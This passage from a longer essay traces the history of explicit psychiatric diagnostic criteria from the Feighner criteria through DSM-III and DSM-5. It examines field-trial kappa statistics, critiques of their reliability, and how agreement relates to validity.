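In 1967 John Feighner, a trainee in the St. Louis department, suggested writing a review of the papers that all trainees there had to read. Robins, Guze and three other colleagues joined him. They found gaps in the papers, and the review turned into a new set of criteria. They worked through one diagnosis at a time in Robins's office and made every change by consensus. The article appeared in 1972, and its criteria became known as the Feighner criteria. They covered 14 illnesses, or 15 if depression that follows another psychiatric illness is counted separately.

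Their criteria for depression were based partly on evidence and partly on guesswork. The group started from a 1957 study by Walter Cassidy, Cohen and others, which required a change of mood and six of ten symptoms. *On the diagnostic and neurobiological origins of bipolar disorder* (Charney, Mullins and colleagues, 2020) quotes Cassidy's explanation for choosing six: "It sounded about right." The group dropped constipation, because most constipated people aren't depressed. They merged poor appetite with weight loss, and slow thinking with loss of concentration. They added guilt, which was prominent in all the surveys they had, and widened insomnia to include sleeping too much. That left eight symptoms, of which a patient needed five. Each change to the list had a reason, but nobody had tested whether five was a better threshold than four or six.

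Feighner's group described their criteria as a synthesis "based on data rather than opinion or tradition". That was fair by the standards of DSM-II, and they did check some of their rules against data. An earlier version of the alcoholism criteria included how much and how often people drank, which proved hard to establish reliably. Guze and his colleagues dropped these questions after reviewing 96 people they had diagnosed as alcoholic and finding that the diagnoses would have been the same without them. The remaining symptoms fell into four groups, and *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders* reports that a definite diagnosis required at least one symptom from each of three groups.

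The St. Louis researchers could also decline to diagnose patients who did not clearly fit a category. They labeled these patients "undiagnosed psychiatric illness", and Guze and colleagues found that the label applied to as many as a third of their cases. Leaving out doubtful cases makes sense in a study of depression, but a hospital still has to treat those patients and enter something on their records.

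### Spitzer takes the criteria to the manual

Spitzer came to the Feighner criteria while working on a large collaborative study of depression, which required psychiatrists in several cities to diagnose patients in the same way. He and the psychologist Jean Endicott worked with Robins to revise and extend them into the Research Diagnostic Criteria, which they first issued in 1975 and published in a journal in 1978. Some rules became simpler. For alcoholism, a single list of 18 symptoms replaced the four groups, and a patient needed three of them. As Spitzer and Endicott added more disorders, Robins kept asking them what the evidence was.

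Also in 1975, Spitzer, Endicott and Robins published an article about the coming revision of the DSM. They wrote that the largest source of unreliability in psychiatric diagnosis was differences in clinicians' inclusion and exclusion rules. Two clinicians might observe the same things and still diagnose differently, because one required hallucinations for schizophrenia and the other did not. This fits Ward and Beck's conclusion that the diagnostic system caused most disagreements.

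The article then recommended explicit criteria for DSM-III and predicted that they would improve both the reliability and the validity of routine diagnosis. Its evidence was about reliability in research, where researchers using the new criteria generally had training in them and often used a standard interview written to match. An ordinary clinician using DSM-III might have neither the training nor the interview. The prediction about validity also depended on the assumption that the rules on which clinicians agreed would pick out the right patients.

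The American Psychiatric Association had put Spitzer in charge of DSM-III, and he persuaded its task force to use criteria throughout the manual. A single member objected, arguing that the criteria were suitable only for research. In *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry*, Spitzer (1989) called the criteria the manual's major innovation and thought they had been possible only because the Research Diagnostic Criteria "tested the water".

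The manual covered far more disorders than the research criteria had. Spitzer counted over 200. Aftab gives 228, from a 2014 count by Roger Blashfield and colleagues, compared with 182 in DSM-II and 106 in DSM-I. Writers usually quote 265. Some give 292, which seems to belong to the 1987 revision, DSM-III-R. The total depends on what counts as a separate diagnosis. Schizophrenia could count as one or five, since DSM-III gives each of its types a code and a definition. On any count, diagnostic rules had spread from about 15 relatively well-studied conditions to more than ten times as many. *A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* lists some of the new categories, including post-traumatic stress disorder and pathological gambling.

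### The depression criteria, step by step

INHN's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of the American Psychiatric Association 3rd Edition*, a transcription from the International Network for the History of Neuropsychopharmacology, reproduces the criteria for a major depressive episode. A clinician can work through them like a short computer program:

1. Check the mood. The patient must have a dysphoric mood (sad, hopeless, irritable or something similar) or have lost interest or pleasure in all or almost all usual activities. The disturbance has to be prominent and relatively persistent.
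2. Count the symptoms. At least four of the following eight must have been present nearly every day for at least two weeks: a change in appetite or weight; sleeping too little or too much; agitation or slowed movement; loss of interest or sex drive; fatigue; feelings of worthlessness or excessive guilt; trouble thinking or concentrating; and thoughts of death or suicide.
3. Look at any periods without the mood symptoms. Bizarre behaviour, or delusions or hallucinations that don't fit the patient's mood, must not dominate them.
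4. Exclude an episode superimposed on schizophrenia, on a shorter illness with the same symptoms (schizophreniform disorder), or on a paranoid disorder.
5. Exclude an episode due to an organic mental disorder, such as one caused by a drug or brain disease, or to uncomplicated bereavement.

A patient who passes all five steps has had a major depressive episode. The diagnosis is then major depression if the patient has never had a manic episode, and bipolar disorder otherwise.

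These criteria are polythetic, meaning that a patient can meet them with any combination of enough listed symptoms. One patient may qualify with insomnia, weight loss, agitation and guilt, and another with oversleeping, weight gain, fatigue and poor concentration. Every symptom counts equally, even if the clinician thinks suicidal thoughts matter more than a poor appetite.

Loss of interest also counts toward both of the first two steps. A patient who has lost interest in almost everything therefore passes the first step and needs only three more symptoms to pass the second, while a patient who is sad but still interested in things needs four. Probably no one would have chosen this difference on clinical grounds, but it can determine whether a patient gets the diagnosis.

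Some of the rules directly address complaints about DSM-II. The psychiatrists in Ward's study had often disagreed about which of a patient's problems was the main one. The fourth step settles this for depression and schizophrenia by not counting a depressive episode superimposed on schizophrenia. DSM-III contained many such priority rules. DSM-III-R removed most of them, and surveys then found far more people with several disorders at once.

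### The judgment that remains

Clinicians no longer had to choose a threshold, but they still had to decide whether each symptom was present. The criteria don't define how much weight loss is "significant", when guilt becomes "excessive or inappropriate", or how little sleep counts as insomnia. The patient's complaint is enough to establish poor concentration, but a subjective feeling of restlessness is not enough to establish agitation, which the clinician has to see or hear about from someone who has seen it.

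A disagreement about one symptom can change the diagnosis of a patient near the threshold. Suppose a depressed patient has exactly four of the eight symptoms, the minimum for the diagnosis, and each clinician independently has a 90% chance of noticing each one and never records a symptom that isn't there. A clinician will notice all four about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), and two clinicians will disagree about the diagnosis about 45% of the time. If the patient has six symptoms, each clinician will notice at least four more than 98% of the time, and they will disagree only about 3% of the time. The same clinicians using the same criteria would therefore look much more reliable in a hospital full of severely ill patients than in a clinic where many patients have four or five symptoms.

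The exclusions require a different kind of judgment. In the fourth step, a clinician must decide whether the patient has schizophrenia, so clinicians who disagree about schizophrenia may also disagree about depression. In the fifth, the clinician must decide what the episode is due to. If the widow who is still depressed four months after her husband's death also sleeps badly, eats little, is always tired and can't concentrate, two clinicians who use DSM-III will now agree that she passes the first two steps. They may still disagree about whether her bereavement is "uncomplicated", because the criterion sets no time limit. DSM-III narrowed their disagreement to one question, which is progress, but the answer determines whether she has a mental disorder.

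### Why DSM-III left out causes

Psychoanalysts and biological psychiatrists could agree that the widow wasn't sleeping, even though they would have disagreed about what caused her depression, so Spitzer's task force tried to describe disorders without assuming a theory of their causes. It also left causes out of the definitions so that researchers could look for them. If a manual defines depressive neurosis as a reaction to internal conflict, no study of depressive neurosis can discover another cause, because a patient without the conflict would not have the disorder.

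Some parts of DSM-III still depended on causes, including the organic disorders and the bereavement exclusion. Brief reactive psychosis had to follow immediately after an event that would distress almost anyone, and post-traumatic stress disorder required a trauma. Cooper and Blashfield note that critics widely accept that the manual failed to be free of theory, though the attempt clearly changed how the criteria were written.

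The manual also let clinicians record a patient's circumstances separately from the diagnosis, by assessing the patient on five "axes". The first was for the main clinical syndromes, such as depression and schizophrenia, the second mostly for personality disorders, and the third for physical illnesses. On the fourth, clinicians rated the severity of recent stress from 1 (none) to 7 (catastrophic), and the manual gave the death of a close relative as one example of a 6. On the fifth, they rated how well the patient had been functioning. So the widow's loss would appear in her assessment even if her clinician diagnosed major depression, but a colleague who saw only the diagnosis would not know about it.

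### What the committee had to decide

Explicit criteria can help clinicians agree on who has a condition, but they can't establish that the condition is a disorder. The American Psychiatric Association had faced that problem in 1973, when it voted to remove homosexuality from DSM-II. Psychiatrists could probably have written very reliable criteria for homosexuality, but those criteria wouldn't have helped them decide whether it belonged in the manual.

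Spitzer thought a classification should start from a general definition of mental disorder that was as free of theory and values as possible. *Mental Disorder* quotes the DSM-III definition, which describes a clinically significant pattern of behaviour or psychological symptoms, typically associated with distress or disability, and adds an inference that the person has some "behavioral, psychological, or biological dysfunction". That wording lets every school of psychiatry supply its own account of the dysfunction. It also leaves a committee to decide when distress is significant and whether a dysfunction lies behind it.

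The task force settled other matters by compromise or expert opinion. To placate psychodynamic clinicians, it kept the word "neurosis" in parentheses after some of the new names. It split alcoholism into abuse and dependence, but *Classification of Alcohol Use Disorders* found no published rationale for the split or for how the symptoms were divided between the two. The experts could not agree on a definition of schizoaffective disorder, which combines features of schizophrenia and mood disorder. The task force acknowledged this in DSM-III and kept the category without criteria, for patients whom a clinician could not confidently place in either group.

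Zubin, the psychologist who had invited Hempel to speak in 1959, reviewed a draft of DSM-III in 1977. He worried that economic and professional concerns had shaped it, and did not consider it a scientific classification. *What kind of science for psychiatry?* criticizes DSM-III more mildly. It says the manual made communication clearer, but describes its symptom counts and durations as "pseudo-precision" because they rested on limited studies.

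An arbitrary threshold can still be useful. If one hospital requires four symptoms for a diagnosis of depression and another requires six, their studies will be hard to compare, and adopting either number at both hospitals solves that problem. But agreement on a threshold doesn't show that it is the right one, and a reader who sees "at least four" in an official manual may assume that somebody tested three and five.

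### Validation as a later step

The introduction to DSM-III acknowledged that the criteria for most categories rested on clinical judgment, and that data on course, outcome, family history and treatment response had not yet fully validated them. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* (2025), the task force knew that validity mattered but had too little information about possible validators, so it left validation for later and hoped that greater reliability would make it possible.

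There was a good argument for this order. If two hospitals define schizophrenia differently and one finds it more often among its patients' relatives, nobody can tell whether the families differ or only the definitions do. Shared criteria let researchers make the comparison, then revise the criteria if the patients turn out to be a mixed group. Robins and Guze's method could hardly work without some agreement on criteria.

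The plan depended on researchers treating the criteria as provisional. If they studied only patients who met the official definition, they could learn a great deal about that group but not whether a different definition would be better. To test the threshold of four symptoms, for instance, they would also have to follow patients with three.

The criteria also made some of the evidence harder to interpret. To diagnose schizophrenia, DSM-III required at least six months of continuous signs of illness and a decline in work, social relations or self-care. Patients who met this definition were likely to do worse than patients who had recovered within a few weeks, whether or not the definition picked out a single disease. If a follow-up study found poor outcomes, the finding would partly reflect how the committee had defined schizophrenia.

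## Did explicit criteria make clinicians agree more?

Before DSM-III came out, Spitzer's task force ran field trials to test whether clinicians using it agreed on diagnoses. The results were good enough that many psychiatrists considered the problem of disagreement solved. Three decades later, in the American Psychiatric Association's field trials for DSM-5, clinicians agreed less about schizophrenia and anxiety than they had in the studies Spitzer and Fleiss had criticized in 1974, and no more about depression. Either the improvement had vanished or the DSM-III and DSM-5 trials had measured different things.

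### The DSM-III field trials

According to the introduction to DSM-III, about 550 clinicians tried out successive drafts on 12,667 patients. To measure agreement, which was only a small part of this work, Spitzer's team invited clinicians around the country to pair up with a colleague, diagnose several patients independently, and send in the results. For about a third of the patients, one clinician conducted an interview and both rated it. The other patients had two separate interviews. The clinicians interviewed in their usual way, without a fixed list of questions.

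In *DSM-III field trials*, Spitzer, Forman and Nee (1979) reported on 281 adults from the first phase. For the main clinical syndromes (Axis I), the overall kappa was 0.78 when the clinicians shared an interview and 0.66 when they held separate ones. For personality disorders and some developmental disorders (Axis II), the kappas were 0.61 and 0.54.

The figures people usually quote come from the second phase, which the manual reported in an appendix. The overall kappa for the first axis was 0.72. Kappa was 0.81 for schizophrenia, compared with Spitzer and Fleiss's average of 0.57 for the older studies. It was 0.83 for affective disorders, up from 0.41, and 0.72 for anxiety disorders, up from 0.45. All three now exceeded the 0.7 that Spitzer and Fleiss considered satisfactory.

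According to its introduction, DSM-III was far more reliable than DSM-II had been in clinicians' hands. In 1984 the psychiatrist Gerald Klerman wrote that "in principle, the reliability problem has been solved". Even critics of DSM-III mostly accepted this. When the American Psychiatric Association began revising the manual a few years later, it announced no plans to test the new version's reliability.

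### Kirk and Kutchins's objections

Two professors of social work, Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins, thought psychiatrists had accepted the claim too easily. In *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM* (1994), they argued that the data had never supported it.

They objected that the trials measured agreement on broad classes of disorder. If one clinician diagnosed paranoid personality disorder and the other narcissistic personality disorder, this counted as perfect agreement, because both are personality disorders. Suppose two clinicians choose the same class for 80% of patients, and the same disorder within that class for three-quarters of those patients. They then agree on the disorder for only 60% of all patients. Hanada and Takahashi tried a Japanese translation of DSM-III on 345 patients at seven facilities and concluded that there were serious problems with the reliability of the specific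 diagnoses.

However, Spitzer and Fleiss's averages for the older studies also included broad classes, such as affective disorders and personality disorder, so the use of broad classes can't explain why the kappa for affective disorders doubled. It is a bigger problem for the claim that the criteria worked, because the criteria define specific disorders, and the trials mostly didn't show whether clinicians agreed on those.

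Kirk and Kutchins also pointed out that many of the kappas were each based on a handful of patients. In the first phase, six of the 13 kappas for children's disorders were a perfect 1.0, but three of those came from a single patient each, one from two patients, and two from four. When only one child in a sample has a diagnosis, kappa is 1 if both clinicians spot it and about 0 if one of them misses it, so it is almost useless for predicting how well the next pair of clinicians would agree.

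The adult samples were only slightly larger. Helena Kraemer, the chief methodologist of the DSM-5 trials, and her colleagues later reviewed the first-phase results for separate interviews and found only three categories with at least 25 cases. The kappas were 0.54 for any personality disorder, 0.59 for affective disorders, and 0.65 for the more severe affective disorders among them. These are probably the most trustworthy figures from the DSM-III trials. They are higher than the older averages of 0.32 for personality disorder and 0.41 for affective disorders, so some of the improvement remains. But the rise for affective disorders, from 0.41 to 0.59, is less than half the apparent rise to 0.83 in the second phase.

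The field trials were also loosely controlled. Clinicians chose their own patients and the colleague they worked with, and nobody checked that the two withheld their opinions until both had made a diagnosis, or that they sent in every result. Colleagues in the same clinic often share habits, so they may agree for reasons unrelated to the manual. In a 1982 study, *The reliability of axis II of DSM-III*, three psychiatrists independently examined the same patients in everyday clinical settings. Their kappas for personality disorders were lower than those from the field trials.

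The hardest objection to answer is that the trials had no comparison group. Spitzer's team didn't have anyone use DSM-II alongside the new manual, and instead compared their results with older studies from other hospitals. Spitzer, Forman and Nee wrote that the higher agreement might be due to the new classification, the separate axis for personality disorders, the systematic descriptions, or the criteria, but the manual's users mostly remembered the criteria.

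Kirk and Kutchins were also struck by how the adjectives used for reliability had changed. In 1974 Spitzer and Fleiss called three kappas of 0.71 to 0.77 "only satisfactory". In 1980 the manual's appendix described reliability for most classes as "quite good", and by 1982 members of the same team were calling it "extremely good", although many of the newer kappas were no higher than the three from 1974.

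### A test with every advantage

Spitzer, his colleague Janet Williams and others published a much more careful study in 1992, using the 1987 revision of the manual. Experienced professionals went through several rounds of training and used a structured interview, the SCID, which sets out what to ask for each criterion. They recorded practice interviews and sent them to headquarters for comments. Two interviewers then separately interviewed each of 592 people at sites in the United States and Germany.

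For the 390 psychiatric patients, the kappas for individual diagnoses ranged from 0.40 to 0.86, with a weighted average of 0.61. For the 202 people who were not psychiatric patients, the average was 0.37. Kirk and Kutchins compared these figures with the average of 0.52 that Spitzer and Fleiss had found across the older studies, and concluded that reliability had improved very little in three decades.

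That is probably too harsh. The older average mixed joint interviews with separate ones and came mostly from broad categories, while the 1992 study used only separate interviews and specific disorders. The 1992 test was harder, so its 0.61 suggests a larger improvement than the nine-point difference between the averages. The 0.37 is also not as bad as it looks, because mental disorders are rarer among people who aren't patients, which lowers kappa.

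But Kirk and Kutchins were right that the study didn't support the claims people had made for DSM-III. Spitzer's own team, with carefully trained interviewers and a script, had not reached the 0.7 he once regarded as the minimum. Ordinary clinicians with only the manual would presumably have done worse.

### The DSM-5 field trials

The DSM-5 trials tested ordinary clinicians. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* reports that 279 clinicians interviewed patients in 2011 at seven adult and four children's sites in the two countries. The clinicians came from several mental health professions, and their training was an introduction to the changes in the manual, similar to what any clinician could get after publication. The trials enrolled 2,246 patients, and over 86% of them had two interviews.

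The organizers removed most of the freedom that the DSM-III clinicians had. Clinicians could no longer drop an awkward case or choose a like-minded partner. Staff at each site screened consecutive patients and randomly assigned each participant to two clinicians, who did not know the patient's earlier diagnoses. Each clinician interviewed the patient in the usual way, then completed a computerized checklist of the criteria and entered the results directly into a central database.

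Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, reported reasonably precise kappas for 23 diagnoses. Fourteen were at least 0.40. Agreement was highest for major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia), at 0.78. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.46 for schizophrenia. Agreement was poor for two of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, major depression (0.28) and generalized anxiety disorder (0.20). A proposed new diagnosis, mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, had a kappa of about zero in adults, and the American Psychiatric Association dropped it.

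The table below shows these figures alongside earlier ones, some of which Boberg and colleagues collected. It includes a 1977 study in which John Helzer and colleagues used explicit criteria and a structured interview before DSM-III existed.

| | Interviews | Schizophrenia | Mood disorders | Anxiety disorders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older studies, averaged in 1974 | Joint and separate | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
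| Helzer and colleagues, 1977 | Separate | 0.58 | Mania 0.82, depression 0.55 | 0.76 |
| DSM-III trials, 1980 | One-third joint | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| DSM-5 trials, 2013 | Separate | 0.46 | Bipolar I 0.56, major depression 0.28 | Generalized anxiety 0.20 |

The categories in each column don't match exactly. "Affective disorders" in the first and third rows covers both mania and depression, so two clinicians who disagreed about which of them a patient had could still count as agreeing. "Anxiety disorders" in DSM-III covers several conditions besides generalized anxiety. Even so, the DSM-5 figures are far below those for DSM-III, and for schizophrenia, where the categories match better, the kappa fell from 0.81 to 0.46.

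### Why was agreement on depression so low?

The criteria for major depression had not changed since DSM-IV, so new wording can't be the reason. For generalized anxiety disorder, Regier and colleagues analyzed the results under both the old and the proposed criteria and found little difference.

Rarity doesn't explain the low agreement on depression either. At the Houston site, which combined a veterans' hospital and a private psychiatric clinic, an estimated 36% of patients had major depression, and the kappa was 0.25. These two numbers imply that the second clinician diagnosed depression about 52% of the time when the first did, and about 27% of the time when the first did not. For post-traumatic stress disorder at the same site, with a kappa of 0.69 and 42% of patients affected, the corresponding figures are 82% and 13%. Clinicians at the same site, seeing the same patients, were therefore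 much more consistent about post-traumatic stress disorder than about depression.

Regier and colleagues suggest this happened because most patients in Houston had several problems at once. Suppose a veteran meets the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, generalized anxiety disorder and alcohol use disorder. One clinician records all four. Another decides the trauma accounts for all the symptoms and records only post-traumatic stress disorder, so they disagree on the other three diagnoses. The Houston kappas fit this account, since the kappa for alcohol use disorder, 0.40, was also lower than the one for post-traumatic stress disorder.

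This is much the same problem that Ward and Beck found in 1962. Later editions removed many of DSM-III's priority rules because the rules discarded useful information about patients. Clinicians could then record more of what was wrong with a patient, but they also had more chances to disagree.

The breadth of the diagnosis probably contributed as well. An editorial on the results, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, points out that major depression covers everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment. Clinicians who are good at spotting symptoms can still disagree often about people near the threshold, as the example of a patient with exactly four symptoms showed.

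The patients were more consistent than the clinicians. They rated their own symptoms before each interview, and the editorial reports an intraclass correlation above 0.6 between the two sets of depression ratings. That figure isn't directly comparable with the clinicians' kappa of 0.28, because two ratings on a scale can partly agree, while a diagnosis is either made or not. But the patients' consistency makes it hard to argue that clinicians disagreed mainly because patients had got better or worse between interviews.

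Agreement on some diagnoses also varied widely between sites. For bipolar I disorder, the kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, so the pooled figure of 0.56 represents neither site well. For borderline personality disorder, it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. Both sites in each pair used the same criteria and checklist, so the differences must have come from the patients, the clinicians or the way they worked. These differences are as large as most of those between editions of the manual.

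### How much agreement is enough?

Kraemer and her colleagues had expected lower kappas. In January 2012, before the results came out, they argued that psychiatrists should judge their diagnoses by the standards of the rest of medicine. They thought a kappa above 0.8 would be close to a miracle, 0.6 to 0.8 would be a reason to celebrate, 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal, and 0.2 to 0.4 would be "acceptable". They cited studies of doctors who examined the same patients twice. Kappas ranged from 0.36 to 0.60 for detecting anemia from the color of the inner eyelid, from 0.39 to 0.43 for diagnosing children's skin infections, and from 0.07 to 0.26 for findings from pelvic examinations.

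Spitzer, Williams and Jean Endicott objected that kappas under 0.6 should cause concern, because psychiatric researchers had long followed Fleiss in treating anything below 0.4 as poor, and the DSM-III trials had reached 0.66 with separate interviews in ordinary practice. They also noted that the researchers who studied skin infections had called their own kappas poor. Three examples of doctors disagreeing don't show that medicine finds such disagreement acceptable.

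Kraemer's team replied that the DSM-III figures were probably inflated because the samples were small, clinicians picked their own patients, and nobody checked that the clinicians worked independently. They also said they had meant 0.2 to 0.4 to be acceptable for rare disorders, where a few random errors can outnumber the true cases.

Each side was right to criticise the other's evidence. The DSM-III trials were too loosely run to show that ordinary clinicians can reach 0.66, and the medical studies were too few to set a standard. But between 19% and 37% of patients had major depression at the four adult sites that tested it, so the defence based on rarity doesn't apply to that diagnosis. Regier and colleagues labelled the range from 0.2 to 0.4 "questionable" when they published the results. In Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*, Kraemer and David Kupfer, who chaired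 the DSM-5 task force, described the same six diagnoses as having acceptable but low reliability.

The two of them defended the trials rather than the kappas. They argued that the new results were a truer picture of how hard it is to diagnose depression, because the DSM-IV trials had used screened patients and specially trained clinicians. This is a good argument for believing the new numbers, but it also implies that clinicians had been disagreeing about depression at this rate for years while the published figures showed higher agreement.

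Whether a kappa of 0.28 is tolerable depends on how the diagnosis will be used. A doctor who will see the patient again can revise a mistaken first impression, and Regier and colleagues suggest that some disorders may need more than one assessment. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard way to estimate the reliability of combined measurements, gives a rough idea of how much this would help. If the clinicians' errors were independent, averaging two assessments would raise a reliability of 0.28 to about 0.44, and averaging four to about 0.61. A researcher who recruits patients for a drug trial after a single interview doesn't get this benefit.

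### How much does the design matter?

The DSM-III and DSM-5 trials differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered. In *Method Matters* (2015), Chmielewski, Clark and colleagues isolated one difference by measuring the reliability of the same diagnoses in two ways. They gave 339 psychiatric patients the SCID, using DSM-IV criteria. For 49 patients, a second clinician made diagnoses from an audio recording of the interview, and for 218, a second clinician conducted a new interview.

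The average kappa was 0.80 from the recordings and 0.47 from the separate interviews. The researchers used the same criteria and structured interview throughout and changed only how the second clinician got the information. That change lowered agreement from about the level reported in earlier field trials to about the level reported in the DSM-5 trials.

Patients' own reports of their symptoms were highly stable between interviews, and patients whose reports did change were no more likely to get a different diagnosis. Most of the disagreement must therefore have come from what the clinicians asked, what the patients chose to tell each of them, and how the clinicians interpreted the answers.

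Rating a recording of an interview hides much of the disagreement that a second interview could reveal. In a structured interview, the clinician asks a few opening questions about each disorder and skips the rest if the answers suggest that the patient doesn't have it. If the interviewer wrongly skips the questions about panic attacks, the recording has no answers to them, and a second clinician rating it will probably agree that there is no sign of panic disorder, though a new interviewer might have asked those questions.

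The gap of 0.33 between the two methods is about as large as the apparent gains from DSM-III, which were 0.24 for schizophrenia, 0.27 for anxiety disorders and 0.42 for affective disorders. The gains may still be real, because the older studies also included joint interviews. In Ash's 1949 study, the psychiatrists all heard the same interview and still mostly disagreed. But we can't attribute a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 between two studies to the criteria without checking how the second clinician learned about the patient.

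### The newest evidence

In July 2026 Boberg and colleagues published the largest recent study of how doctors use psychiatric diagnoses. 1,038 doctors in 19 countries made 1,902 diagnoses of nine written cases, choosing from a list of 30 common ICD-10 disorders. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.48 on the same scale as kappa.

The doctors would have agreed 13.1% of the time by chance, which left 86.9% that they could have achieved beyond chance. An alpha of 0.48 means that they achieved 48% of that, or about 41.7 percentage points, for a total agreement of about 55%. The researchers also counted matches directly, by comparing every pair of doctors who had read the same case, and got 55.3%.

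In 1962, Beck's psychiatrists agreed on 54% of their patients. The similarity to Boberg's result is partly a coincidence, because the two studies used different lists of diagnoses and very different methods. But Beck's pairs interviewed their patients separately, while Boberg's doctors all read the same text and had a shorter list to choose from. Under those conditions, one might have expected sixty years of work on diagnosis to produce a clear improvement.

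Agreement also varied widely around the average, depending on the case. For a fairly typical case of bipolar disorder, 94% of doctors chose the reference diagnosis, as did 92% for obsessive-compulsive disorder and 88% for depression. Two doctors reading the bipolar case would agree about 88% of the time. But in one of the three cases of schizophrenia, 41% of doctors diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and only 37% schizophrenia, so two doctors would agree about a third of the time. Across all nine cases, 66% of the diagnoses matched the reference.

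Four of the nine cases were of schizophrenia or the related schizotypal disorder. Alpha would have been higher if Boberg and colleagues had replaced some of these with cases like the bipolar one, so the 0.48 doesn't measure agreement across psychiatry as a whole. But the responses behind it show that clinicians who can identify a textbook case of obsessive-compulsive disorder also diagnose it in a patient who has obsessions and psychosis.

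In such patients, ICD-10 gives schizophrenia precedence over the disorders ranked below it, but many of the doctors evidently didn't apply this rule. The researchers had not told them to use the criteria, so the study shows how doctors diagnose when explicit criteria exist, but not how well they would agree if they followed them exactly. ICD-10 also gives clinicians looser guidelines than the DSM does, and keeps its strictest criteria for a separate research edition. Experience made no detectable difference to agreement. Alpha was 0.50 for psychiatrists and 0.45 for doctors still training in psychiatry, a gap that could be due to chance.

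In the DSM-III trials, Spitzer's team had clinicians diagnose written case summaries, and Kirk and Kutchins note that agreement was lower than with live interviews. This result casts some doubt on the researchers' view that agreement in clinics is probably lower still.

Agreement looks better in studies of structured interviews. Weiyi Xie and colleagues combined 46 studies, with 8,146 participants, that repeated a standardized diagnostic interview with the same people. HealthDay's *Diagnostic Interviews May Not Be Reliable for Behavioral Health Diagnoses* (2026) gives their pooled kappa as 0.69 overall, 0.65 for mental disorders, and 0.55 for schizophrenia and other psychoses that don't accompany mood disorders. On the scale that Kraemer proposed in 2012, 0.69 would be a reason to celebrate, though HealthDay presented the results as disappointing in its headline.

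*Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) reports similar figures from 93 studies of adults, with pooled kappas of 0.70 for psychotic disorders, 0.65 for anxiety disorders and 0.60 for post-traumatic stress disorder. Only a conference abstract has been published, and it doesn't separate joint interviews from repeated ones. If many of the studies used recordings, the kappas will be higher than they would be if a second doctor interviewed each patient separately.

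In both reviews, results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. For psychotic disorders, Di Forti and colleagues estimate that 97% of this variation reflects real differences between the studies. A pooled kappa of 0.70 is therefore an average over very different situations, and agreement in a particular clinic could easily be well above or below it. The ranking of the disorders is also unstable. Post-traumatic stress disorder had the lowest agreement in this review but some of the highest in the DSM-5 trials.

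### The criteria, the interviews or the training?

In research settings, agreement has probably improved moderately since the 1960s. The average kappa was about 0.5 in the studies that Spitzer and Fleiss reviewed. With explicit criteria, a structured interview and trained interviewers, kappa is now often 0.6 to 0.7, even when two clinicians interview the patient separately, although Chmielewski found 0.47.

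There is no good evidence that agreement generally improved in ordinary practice. The DSM-5 kappas for schizophrenia, depression and generalized anxiety disorder are no better than the figures from before 1980. Clinicians may have improved, and the stricter design of the DSM-5 trials may have hidden it, since the older studies never randomly assigned patients to clinicians at eleven sites. That possibility leaves it uncertain whether agreement rose, but it doesn't support the 1980 claim that agreement had risen a great deal.

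The criteria were available in both settings, so the difference between them must have other causes. The structured interview is a likely one. In the DSM-5 trials, clinicians had the criteria on a computer in front of them, but each decided what to ask. A checklist entry for excessive worry is of little use if the clinician spends the hour on the patient's combat experience and never asks about worry. The SCID requires both clinicians to ask about it. Training probably helps too, by teaching interviewers how severe a symptom has to be before it counts, which the criteria mostly leave open. Segal, Hersen and colleagues (1993), in *Reliability of Diagnosis in Older Psychiatric Patients Using the Structured Clinical Interview*, credited both explicit criteria and structured interviews with improving agreement.

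None of these studies can show exactly how much each factor raised agreement, because researchers who used structured interviews usually also trained their interviewers and often chose clearer cases. Helzer's 1977 results suggest that the effect also depends on the disorder. With explicit criteria and a structured interview, agreement on anxiety was 0.76, compared with 0.45 in the older studies, while agreement on schizophrenia was almost the same, at 0.58 compared with 0.57.

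The criteria were probably still necessary. An interviewer can't follow a script for diagnosing depression until somebody has decided which symptoms count and how many a patient must have, and the SCID takes those decisions from the manual. If the criteria leave out an important feature of an illness, two trained interviewers will both fail to ask about it, and the omission won't lower their kappa.

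## How can agreement rise while validity falls?

Agreement can hide errors, and some critics of DSM-III argue that trying to agree also made psychiatrists' diagnoses less accurate. *What kind of science for psychiatry?* describes a growing concern that reliability "was bought at the price of validity".

People who argue about this often treat three true claims as one: that agreement doesn't prove validity, that low agreement limits validity, and that pursuing agreement can reduce validity. Psychiatrists have a reason to write explicit criteria because low agreement limits validity, but they also have a reason to worry about which criteria they write, because pursuing agreement can reduce validity.

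### Why low agreement limits validity

The square-root rule, which describes how random error limits a diagnosis's correlation with anything else, comes from classical test theory. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017) set out the reasoning in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*. Each observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E. T is the average score a person would get if we could repeat the measurement many times under identical conditions. Reliability is the share of the variation in X that comes from differences in T.

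Suppose the errors are random, meaning that they average out to zero and have no relationship with the true score or with the outcome Y that we want to predict. Then

correlation of X with Y = √(reliability of X) × correlation of T with Y

The last term can't exceed 1, so the square root of the reliability is the most that the correlation can be.

To estimate reliability, we need two measurements with the same true score and independent errors, and two clinicians' diagnoses of the same patient can serve as these. Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues show in *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) that kappa equals the ordinary correlation between two raters' ratings when both say yes equally often, which is why kappa fits into the formula.

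The limit can fail if the errors aren't random. For example, a clinician who is too pessimistic about a patient may diagnose schizophrenia and later underrate the patient's recovery. The same pessimism would then bias both the diagnosis and the outcome rating, which could make them correlate more strongly than the formula permits.

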